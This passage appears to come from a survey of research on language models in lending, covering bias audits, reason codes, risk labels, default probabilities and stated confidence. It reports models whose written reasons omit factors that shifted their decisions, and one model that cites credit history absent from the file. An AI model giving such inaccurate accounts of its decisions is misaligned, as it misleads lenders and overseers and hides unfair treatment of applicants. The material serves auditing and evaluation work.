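In one of the four output fields, the model had to list the facts it had ignored. With emotional stories, 54% of responses listed something emotional there, compared with 5% with neutral passages. This is evidence that the models had noticed the stories, which the decisions alone could not provide. But the model generates the list itself, so the list doesn't prove that those facts had no influence. In this study, the evidence that they had no influence comes from comparing decisions on matched files.

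In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of comparison on mortgage applications, without giving the models explicit approval rules. They took real applications that US lenders had denied and made two versions of each. One kept the figures for the original neighbourhood, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents made up a large share of the population. The other used figures from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. They tested 8,373 pairs on four models with four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

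The models answered in two lines, with a decision on the first and a list of reason codes on the second. The nine codes are the ones US lenders use to report mortgage denials, and include debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral and "Other".

Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the matched White-neighbourhood versions, a gap of 20.6 points when calculated before rounding. Mistral-7B denied 20.9% of both versions in the same group, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found no gap there. But among the pairs where it denied both versions (fewer than 80 in this group), it gave "Other" as the reason for 51.3% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood ones.

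Some of the codes had no basis in the file. The prompt contained no credit history, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, often cited credit history as a reason for denial. In the Georgia comparison of Black and White neighbourhoods, it did so in 52.6% of the Black-neighbourhood versions and 45.9% of the White-neighbourhood ones. Because the format put the decision first, the codes could not have influenced it. A lender can prevent this error by removing "credit history" from the permitted codes when the file has no credit data. The code "Other" is harder to check because it isn't specific, and it's a poor fit for US rules that require lenders to give specific reasons.

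Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably help. An instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average denial gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to comply with anti-discrimination law raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Under the same instruction, the number of state and group combinations in which the minority-neighbourhood version received "Other" significantly more often rose from 20 to 35, out of 60, across the four models.

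These results may overstate the gaps a lender would see with a newer model and a complete file. All four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the prompts didn't use the chat format that each model was trained on. The files also lacked credit scores and savings, which could have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood figures. Agarwal and colleagues used a single output format, so their audit can't show whether the format contributed to the gaps.

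A written explanation can hold more detail than a code, but it can also leave out what changed the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models with 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model proposed attributes that might affect a decision, such as gender or writing style, and for each attribute produced two versions of each application that differed in it. The researchers looked for attributes that significantly shifted approvals but that the tested model's written reasoning seldom gave as a factor, with a cut-off of 30% of the cases in which the decision changed.

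On loans, the shifts that met both conditions ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five models favoured female applicants, and both Gemma 3 models favoured formally written applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Its reasoning never cited the sentence about religion.

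A reason field in a loan record could have the same gap, even if every statement in it is true of the file. Mentioning an attribute also doesn't show whether it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted demographic details and called them irrelevant to underwriting. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such remarks as mentions, so their filter could exclude an attribute that still affected Grok's decisions. Some of the measured shifts may also have come from unintended differences between the two versions. An automated check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for such problems but probably missed some.

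### Rate tiers and forced choices

A graded field can show differences that an approve-or-deny field misses. For example, two applicants could both be approved but charged different interest rates. In the lending task in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), the model returns an approval decision and an interest-rate tier from 1 (the best rate) to 5, with no field for reasons. The researchers gave each of 12 loan profiles six names associated with different combinations of race and gender, and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B under five prompts.

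Haiku's approval decisions could show little difference between names. It approved 94% of the profiles designed as borderline and 36% of those designed as clear refusals. Its rate tiers varied more. The gap between the highest and lowest tier for the same profile under six names averaged 0.67 to 0.83 of a tier, depending on the prompt.

That looks like unequal treatment, but identical requests also produced different tiers. The comparison has to allow for the number of names, because the range of six random values tends to be wider than the difference between two. If $R_k$ is the range of $k$ independent values with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then

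$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_6]}{\mathbb{E}[R_2]} = \frac{2.534\,\sigma}{1.128\,\sigma} \approx 2.25.$$

A lender that compared the spread across six names with the difference between two identical runs would therefore see a ratio of about 2.25 even if names had no effect. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft. They found that Haiku's spread was only 0.71 to 0.82 times the range expected from six noisy runs.

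They also tested whether the same groups consistently received better or worse tiers, and found no significant effect in lending after correcting for multiple tests. With 12 profiles and three runs of each request, the test had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group's tier, but only a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5, so a smaller pricing difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

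Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, obtained a graded measure without adding a field. They asked Gemma-3-12B to decide on mortgage applications and masked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny. They then read the margin between the two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

$$M = \text{logit}_A - \text{logit}_B, \qquad P(A \mid A \text{ or } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}.$$

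A positive margin means approval, and a larger margin means a stronger preference for approval. Above a credit score of about 600, the average margin rose steadily with the score. The margin can therefore distinguish a narrow denial from a clear one, although the decision field records both the same way.

However, the margin shows only the model's preference between the two permitted answers. In the earlier example of a file without proof of income, the model put most of its probability on asking for documents, but the margin would be $\ln(0.12/0.06) \approx 0.69$, the same as if it had given APPROVE 0.60 and DENY 0.30. Tripathy and Buckmann call the margin "confidence", but they didn't compare it with repayments or correct decisions, so their work doesn't show that the margin is calibrated.

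The letters themselves can also affect the result. The version of Gemma without instruction training approved every application, which Tripathy and Buckmann attribute to "A" being a more common token than "B" in its training data. A lender that uses forced choices should swap the letters and check that the decisions stay the same.

In the instruction-trained model, decisions and margins were nearly equal across names. For 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or White Americans, the approval rates were 27.1% and 27.3%. But the model's internal activations differed between the two sets of names. Tripathy and Buckmann added a multiple of the average difference to the activations in the model's middle layers. Adding 40 times the average difference turned almost all of 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. The opposite change had little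 effect on applicants with Black-associated names. The experiment shows that the model retains information that could change its decisions but isn't visible in its decisions or margins. The intervention was too large to show that names affect ordinary decisions.

### Adding risk-level and confidence fields

None of these five studies isolates the effect of adding risk-level and confidence fields to a lending schema. Chun and Elkins removed two fields, which listed the facts the model had used and those it had ignored, but left tiered loan risk ratings to future work. Morla and colleagues always asked for the rate tier alongside the approval. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried a score from 0 to 9, which rose with the applicant's credit score, but it replaced the decision. Chatterjee's crossword experiment removed confidence fields, with little effect on the answers, but solving crosswords is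 very different from lending.

To separate the two effects, a lender could extend the earlier test of the confidence field, including its repeated runs, to four schemas: the decision alone, the decision with a risk level, the decision with a confidence number, and the decision with both. The fourth is needed because the fields may interact. A model that has just written "high risk" may be less likely to approve, or may report lower confidence when it does approve. The order of the fields should stay fixed. The lender should also count invalid records, since the two-field schema in Chun and Elkins's test failed less than half as often as the four-field one.

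## Risk levels and stated probabilities of default

A lender can produce a risk level by estimating a borrower's probability of default and applying cut-offs to it. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, describes a research prototype that works this way. A conventional statistical model, not a language model, estimates the probability $p$ that a loan will default, and software then assigns the level:

$$\text{risk level} = \begin{cases} \text{low} & \text{if } p < 0.15,\\ \text{medium} & \text{if } 0.15 \le p < 0.30,\\ \text{high} & \text{if } p \ge 0.30. \end{cases}$$

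Tiwari chose these bands to organise the output and doesn't present them as an industry standard. They discard a lot of detail. An applicant at 29% gets the same label as one at 16% but a different label from one at 31%. CredWise also predicts default for anyone at 23% or above, so "medium" includes both predicted repayments and predicted defaults. In the earlier example, where a default cost £8,000 and a review £200, the lender could automatically approve only applicants below 2.5%. The "low" label can't support that decision because it covers applicants at both 2% and 14%.

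The bands also depend on accurate probabilities. On loans from 2018, the statistical model's raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.286, almost twice the width of the medium band. Recalibration reduced the ECE to 0.059, still enough to move many applicants across a cut-off.

When a language model writes "medium" and the schema gives no cut-offs, the lender can't tell which probabilities the word covers. An applicant with a 12% chance of default is medium-risk under the 10–30% range used earlier and low-risk under Tiwari's bands. The word might also mean "about average for this kind of loan". The lender can't compare it with a cost threshold or calculate a Brier score from it. The lender could measure how often past "medium" borrowers defaulted, but that rate would apply only while the model kept using the word the same way.

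### How reliably models assign the labels

Stating the rules in the prompt helps less than one might expect. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) described a borrower to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The borrower had an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt defined medium risk as debt payments of 30% to 50% of income, or one missed payment. This borrower's debt payments are 40% of income, so the right answer is "medium".

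They worded the question in five ways and ran each version 100 times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. The share of right answers depended strongly on the wording, and in every error the model labelled the borrower "high". Telling the model to review the ratio before answering didn't fix the problem, and some rewordings made it worse.

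One version of the prompt asked for the label first and an explanation on the next line. Some responses began with "High risk", then calculated the 40% ratio and changed the label to "Medium risk". The final label was always correct, but software that reads only the first line would have recorded the wrong one in those cases. A record that puts the risk level first could lead to the same error and may leave no room for the correction.

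The paper's second task, naming the best music album ever, shows the effect of temperature more clearly. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 2.0 reduced the share of the most common answer from 90% to 82% of 50 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the sentence "I am American" at the lower temperature reduced that share to 36%, so wording mattered far more than temperature in this task. Neither task shows how other models would behave, and the lending task used only one borrower.

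A model may also have to put into words a probability that another system has calculated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on this, using a simulated forecasting system that produced 100 estimates of the same risk. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The scenarios included floods, cancer and gambling, but not lending.

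The main score, from 0 to 1, measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values, with a penalty for phrases it never used. The paper calls this calibration, but the score mostly tests ordering. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how tightly the estimates clustered. When the researchers instead measured certainty by the variance of the forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

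The researchers also compared the likelihood phrases with published probability ranges, because the ordering score doesn't show whether "likely" stands for the right range. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average, and seven other models, most of them small, were off by 0.24 to 0.41. Giving the models the summary figures directly didn't improve their choice of words, which suggests that they have trouble with the wording rather than the arithmetic.

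A lender can avoid both problems by asking the model for a probability of default and using ordinary code to assign the risk level from it. The label will then always match the probability, though the probability itself may be inaccurate.

### How well models estimate the chance of an outcome

Two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes, so even a perfect forecaster would often have to put the probability of default at 20% or 40%. A trivia question, by contrast, has one right answer, and a well-informed model should be nearly certain of it.

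In an early large test of this ability, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 models ten facts about a person from US census records, such as age and occupation, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They obtained probabilities both from the token probabilities of a multiple-choice answer and by asking for a number between 0 and 1. AUROC here measures how well these probabilities separate high earners from lower earners, rather than right answers from wrong ones.

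| Model and method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for a number | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B (chat version), multiple choice | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B (chat version), asked for a number | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost, trained on 1.5 million records | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

When asked multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o mini ranked people well by their likelihood of having a high income but gave scores too close to 0 or 1. About 37% of the people were high earners, so always answering 0.37 would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the model's 0.24. Asking for a number instead fixed most of this problem for GPT-4o mini but little of it for Llama 3 70B. An average can also hide differences between groups. At the same true probability of a high income, Mixtral 8x22B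 scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people. A lender that applied one cut-off to such scores would hold Black applicants to a higher standard than Asian applicants.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, extended the test to 31 datasets from fields including finance and medicine. "Zero-shot" means the models saw no labelled examples. All the scores came from token probabilities, so the results apply only indirectly to probabilities that a model states in its answer. The median AUROC was 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.82 for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models tested. The median ECE was 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.24 for GPT-4o mini.

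A calibration curve plots observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, and a perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Many of the curves lay almost entirely on one side of the diagonal, which means the model's probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low. The models had often recognised which features mattered but misjudged how common the outcome was.

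Errors of this kind make fixed cut-offs unreliable but don't change the ranking. Suppose three applicants have true default probabilities of 5%, 12% and 20%, and a model gives them 35%, 45% and 60%. The order is right, but all three would be high-risk under Tiwari's bands. A lender could still use the scores to decide which files to review first. Scores near 0 or 1 also tended to be more accurate, so Ren and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide when a model should abstain. This worked best on tasks where the model already predicted the outcome well, and on some tasks it did no better than chance.

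A model's success on one prediction task is a poor guide to its success on another, even with the same data. When the researchers had the models predict other columns of each dataset, only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. So a model that accurately predicts a borrower's income or home ownership may still predict default badly. The models' own predictions of how well they would do were comparatively unreliable.

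If misjudged base rates are the main problem, giving the model comparable rates might help. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested something similar in cybersecurity. It gave models the success rates of several AI agents on a set of tasks and had them estimate a withheld rate. Their ECEs were only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Those rates were averages over many attempts, but a lender needs a probability for one borrower.

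AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to a lender's JSON record in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using real loans from LendingClub, a US online lender whose records Tiwari also used. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a JSON object containing the probability of full repayment and a short explanation. The language models had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for LightGBM, a conventional model trained on similar loans. Averaging the best language model with LightGBM gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

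Even the trained model was far from perfect, because a loan file lacks much of the information that determines whether the loan is repaid. The language models' scores may overstate their ability to judge risk, since each file included LendingClub's credit grade and interest rate, which already reflect a risk assessment. AlMarri and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so their study doesn't show whether 80% of the loans given an 80% probability of repayment were repaid.

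### A credit test in which the true probability is known

In real data, each borrower either defaults or repays, so nobody can observe whether that borrower's true risk was 10% or 40%. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating outcomes in three artificial worlds: peer review, covert information transfer and credit risk. In the credit world, a model reads a short memo about a company and estimates the probability that the company will default within a year.

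The simulation creates each company in five steps:

1. It draws an industry, a state of the economy and a level from 0 to 2 for each of eight factors, such as cash generation, cash buffer and access to refinancing.
2. It converts the levels into amounts. Cash generation is worth 3, 5 or 7 units, for example, and the cash buffer 1, 3 or 5. Some amounts depend on the economy, so refinancing is worth only 40% as much in a contraction as in an expansion.
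3. It draws a hidden adjustment $R$, which is 0 with probability 0.76, $-1$ or $+1$ with probability 0.09 each, and $-3$ or $+3$ with probability 0.03 each.
4. It applies a fixed rule. The company defaults if
$$\text{cash generation} + \text{cash buffer} + \text{refinancing} + R < \text{debt service} + \text{principal due}.$$
5. It writes the memo from fixed phrases. The memo never includes $R$, and at the medium difficulty setting it also leaves out the cash buffer. It adds eight irrelevant details, such as the number of charts in the company's report.

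The rule leaves nothing to chance once all the amounts are known. The uncertainty comes entirely from what the memo omits, and because the researchers set the probability of every hidden state, they can calculate its effect exactly. If $z$ stands for a complete state of the world,

$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{memo}) = \frac{\text{total probability of the states } z \text{ that fit the memo and lead to default}}{\text{total probability of the states } z \text{ that fit the memo}}.$$

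Take a company in a steady economy with moderate cash generation (5) and partial access to refinancing (1.5). It has moderate debt service (2), little exposure to interest rates and a large amount of principal due (6). It owes 8 and has 6.5 before counting its cash buffer, so it defaults if the buffer plus $R$ is less than 1.5. The memo leaves three possibilities for the buffer:

| Cash buffer | Probability of this buffer | Values of $R$ that cause default | Chance of default with this buffer |
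|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | −3, −1, 0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.25 | none | 0 |

The true probability of default given the memo is therefore $0.48 \times 0.88 + 0.27 \times 0.03 = 0.43$. This is the best estimate any model can make from the memo, so an answer of 0.43 is correct whether or not this company defaults.

Dai and colleagues measure the distance between the true probability $p$ and the model's probability $q$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

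$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

KL divergence is zero only when $q = p$. Otherwise it equals the extra penalty that $q$ would incur on average, compared with $p$, under log loss, a scoring rule whose penalty is $-\ln$ of the probability given to the actual outcome. For the company above, an answer of 0.20 has a divergence of 0.14 and an answer of 0.02 has one of 1.01, so unjustified near-certainty receives the largest penalty. About 21% of the simulated companies default, so a model that answered 0.21 every time would score well on ECE, but its average KL divergence would be well above zero.

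The researchers compared eight generative models with eight decision models, which return a probability for each permitted option instead of generating text. Each model received 25 example memos labelled with their outcomes but not their true probabilities, then estimated the risk of 900 new companies at the medium setting. The researchers told the generative models to give the probability of default, even when default was unlikely, and not their confidence in the chosen answer. A lender could remove the ambiguity of a bare "confidence" field by using the same wording in the field's description.

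Claude Sonnet 5.5, a generative model, had the lowest average divergence on credit. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest, with a list price of $0.02 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for Sonnet. Decision models held 10 of the 14 places on the three worlds' price–quality frontiers. A model earned a place if no cheaper model in the same world gave better probabilities. The researchers didn't test whether the differences that determined those places were statistically significant.

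In a separate comparison, raising the number of labelled examples from 0 to 50 improved both models' credit estimates. GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, started with the lower divergence, but Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, improved more. The improvement in both makes sense because a memo alone doesn't show how much each factor matters or how common default is. A lender with even a few dozen repaid and defaulted loans could try including them in the prompt.

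The benchmark tests probabilities more cleanly than any real portfolio could, but it is also an easier reading task. Its memos state that cash flow is "strong" or refinancing "limited", whereas a lender's model may have to infer this from accounts and bank statements. The companies also follow invented rules, so a good score doesn't show that a model can accurately estimate how often real borrowers default.

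### Why repayment records can mislead

A lender checking stated default probabilities against its own records has outcomes only for the applicants it approved, a problem statisticians call selective labels. The LendingClub studies have the same gap because their data cover only loans that the company issued. Tiwari also kept only loans that had been fully repaid or written off. Loans from 2018 had less time to reach either outcome, so the 15.75% default rate among the 2018 loans he kept may differ from the eventual rate for all loans made that year.

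A lender's past decisions can also change the outcomes it does see. Suppose 100 borrowers have identical files, and the lender randomly gives half of them a payment holiday. Five of those 50 default, compared with 15 of the 50 on standard terms. The overall default rate is 20%, but the risk on standard terms is 30%. A model trained or tested on the combined records would understate the risk of lending to similar borrowers without the payment holiday.

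A probability of default therefore needs a decision attached to it. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out the problem for child welfare, healthcare and employment, and the same reasoning applies to loans. Let $X$ be the applicant's recorded details, $D$ the decision that the lender made and $Y$ the recorded outcome, with 1 for default. Let $Y(d)$ be the outcome that would follow if the lender made decision $d$, such as approval on standard terms. Then

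$$P\bigl(Y(d)=1 \mid X=x\bigr) = P\bigl(Y=1 \mid X=x,\, D=d\bigr).$$

The left side is the risk the lender wants to know. The right side is the default rate among similar applicants who actually received decision $d$, which is 30% for standard terms in the example. The two are equal under four assumptions:

- **Consistency:** for anyone who received decision $d$, the recorded outcome is $Y(d)$.
- **No interference:** one applicant's outcome doesn't depend on the decisions made about others.
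- **Conditional ignorability:** among applicants with the same recorded details, the decision is unrelated to what would happen under $d$.
- **Overlap:** every kind of applicant for whom the lender needs a prediction had some chance of receiving $d$.

Lending often breaks the third assumption, because underwriters may know things that aren't in the file. Suppose another 100 applicants have identical files, but an underwriter phones them and learns that 40 are about to lose their jobs. If all 100 were approved, 6 of the 60 with secure jobs would default (10%), as would 16 of the other 40 (40%), so the true default rate for this file is 22%. The underwriter approves all 60 with secure jobs and only 10 of the rest. Six of those 60 and four of those 10 default, so the records show 10 defaults in 70 loans, or 14%.

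Under Tiwari's bands, this file would be low-risk at 14% and medium-risk at 22%. A language model that stated 22% would look too pessimistic when checked against the records, and one that stated 14% would look perfectly calibrated. If the lender had recorded the phone calls, it could correct the 14% by weighting each loan by one over the chance of approval. Each loan to someone with a secure job would count once and each other loan would count four times, which gives $(6 \times 1 + 4 \times 4)/100 = 22\%$. If the underwriter had declined all 40 applicants without secure jobs, the overlap assumption would fail too, and no weighting could recover their risk.

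A lender that asks a language model to build a risk model from past records also can't assume it will notice the problem. Zhang and Coston asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write such code in their three settings. Without a hint, the six older models never accounted for past decisions in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation included the fact that past decisions affected outcomes, but the code didn't account for it. Prompts that spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure raised the success rate to 99–100%.

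Those instructions can't supply outcomes that the lender never recorded. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally decline, accept the extra losses, and measure their default rate.

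## How models choose the confidence number they report

A model writes a confidence number such as "0.95" token by token, like any other text. The number can depend on which numbers usually follow similar text, how the prompt words the question, and what information the model's internal state contains about the answer. Researchers have studied all three influences, but almost entirely on questions with known answers, not on loans. A lender can check stated probabilities against repayments once its loans have ended, but the comparison doesn't explain how the model chose them.

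### Round numbers and the range of the scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that test common misconceptions). Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

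| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers | Accuracy at that value | Sensitivity, 0–100 scale | Sensitivity, 0–20 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 1.22 | 1.34 |

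Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% confidence in about two-thirds of its answers, and 79% of those were right. A lender that automated every decision with a reported confidence above 90% would accept all of these answers, including the 21% that were wrong. Raising the cut-off wouldn't filter out the wrong answers, because they have the same reported confidence as the right ones.

The last two columns show meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity that psychologists developed to study how well people judge their own answers. It compares how often right and wrong answers receive high confidence. Choose a cut-off, and let $H$ be the share of right answers above it and $F$ the share of wrong answers above it. In Dai and Wang's version,

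$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones pass the cut-off, meta-d′ is $0.84 - (-0.25) = 1.09$. If the two shares are equal, it is zero, and high confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

Every model separated right from wrong answers better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. The 0–20 scale also beat scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–50, and it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.02 to 0.04 compared with 0–100. This improvement in separation is small in practice. With the cut-off set so that 30% of wrong answers pass, it raises the share of right answers that pass from 91% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 76% to 79% for Qwen3-30B, which improved most.

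Even these gains are somewhat uncertain. Dai and Wang used cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.95, which are also among the values the models report most often, so a slight change in which round number a model usually reports can move many answers across a cut-off. The accuracies are also odd. GPT-5.2 got 78% on GSM8K, less than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored in Le's test of field names, so something in the set-up may have lowered GPT-5.2's score.

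The advantage of the 0–20 scale must come from changing which confidence level a model picks, since the scale offers no finer detail in practice. Its 21 values correspond exactly to the multiples of five between 0 and 100, which the models already chose for 89% to 97% of their answers on the 0–100 scale. Token probabilities from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B support this explanation. On the 0–100 scale, the two models put 92% and 94% of their probability on multiples of five, compared with 67% and 70% on the 0–20 scale, where only 5 of the 21 values are multiples of five. They still preferred round numbers on the shorter scale, but less strongly.

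The preference for multiples of five was easier to see on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of answers were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's answers fell clearly outside the permitted range. Constrained decoding would force such answers into range, so the lender would have no sign that the model had misread the scale.

Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered every model's sensitivity. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models kept writing numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's sensitivity fell from 1.84 to 1.38. A lender could restrict the field to 50–100, since a model that is less than 50% confident in one of two decisions should choose the other. Unlike Dai and Wang's shifted scales, that scale would keep the ordinary meaning of a percentage, so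 it might work better, but the lender would still need to test it.

### Whose answer it is and how the prompt sounds

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed six open models MMLU questions, placed each of the four options in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct.

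Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. When the models chose from seven labels between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the gap was 27 points. The gap for percentages ranged from under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the one commercial model tested, had gaps of 11 points for percentages and 22 for labels. Deference to users would have produced the opposite pattern. The result fits better with Kumaran's finding that reported confidence tracks a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Part of the gap could also come from the wording, because the question referred to "your answer" when it was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's.

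Only one of the four options can be right, so a coherent set of confidences would add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated percentages by 0.18 on average. But three of every four answers in that test were wrong by design, so almost any change that lowered the models' confidence would have lowered their ECE. The method also reduced ECE by 0.06 to 0.15 on average on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options.

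When a model writes a loan decision and its confidence in the same record, it is rating its own answer. To have the model rate the decision as if it came from someone else, a lender would have to make a second call that quotes the decision in the user's message and asks for the probability that it is correct. The lower numbers from this second call could be too low if most of the model's decisions are right.

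The tone of a prompt can also change the reported number. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models on tasks with a few fixed answer options. It compared stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 10, with the token probability of the chosen option. It added criticism ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), praise, or an irrelevant remark, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, before the question.

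Critical, praising and nonsensical remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. That correlation was already weak, averaging 0.135 across individual questions. Token probabilities are often miscalibrated too, so a weaker correlation doesn't prove that the stated numbers became less accurate. But criticism, praise and nonsense can't all be good reasons for more confidence in the same answer. A lender that edits the opening of its prompt, even without changing the lending rules, should check whether the confidence numbers have changed before it keeps using the old cut-off.

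### Percentages and categories

Whether a model gives a confidence rating at all can depend on the format of the question. Zhang and Coston found this in a follow-up to their study of models that write code for risk prediction, using 1,260 child-welfare responses from the six older models. They asked each model how confident it was that its choice of training data avoided the distortion caused by past decisions. One version asked for a percentage and the other for a category from "very confident" to "not at all confident". Both allowed "N/A" if the code made no attempt to avoid the distortion.

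| Answer when asked for a percentage | Answer when asked for a category | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Category | 832 |
| N/A | Category | 331 |
| N/A | N/A | 57 |
| N/A | Category and N/A together | 36 |
| Percentage | N/A | 4 |

In 331 cases, about a quarter of the total, the model answered N/A to the first version but chose a confidence category in the second. The reverse happened four times. Both versions had the same code and the same preceding conversation.

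When asked for their confidence as a percentage, models answered N/A for 75% of the responses whose code failed to correct for past decisions and 13% of those whose code did correct for them, so an N/A answer helped identify the failures. Most of this information was lost when models chose from categories instead, unless they chose "not at all confident", which a reviewer might read in much the same way as N/A. The change of scale may not be the cause, because the percentage version also explained N/A in a separate sentence, while the category version listed it as the last of five options.

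A lender might let a model leave the confidence field empty. If the lender then changes the field from a number to a category, the model may give a rating in some records where it would have left the field empty before, even though its decisions are no better.

Categories, like risk levels, also discard detail. In a small test on GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. The winning answer was right 78.3% of the time with scores from 0 to 10, 75.3% with three verbal labels, and 73.1% when every vote counted equally.

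### What happens inside the model

Despite the habits and wording effects described so far, models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes for each token as it processes text) seem to contain information about whether their answers are right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57.2% right but stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7%. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. Cacioli also trained simple classifiers to predict correctness from the activations, and these reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on which activations they used.

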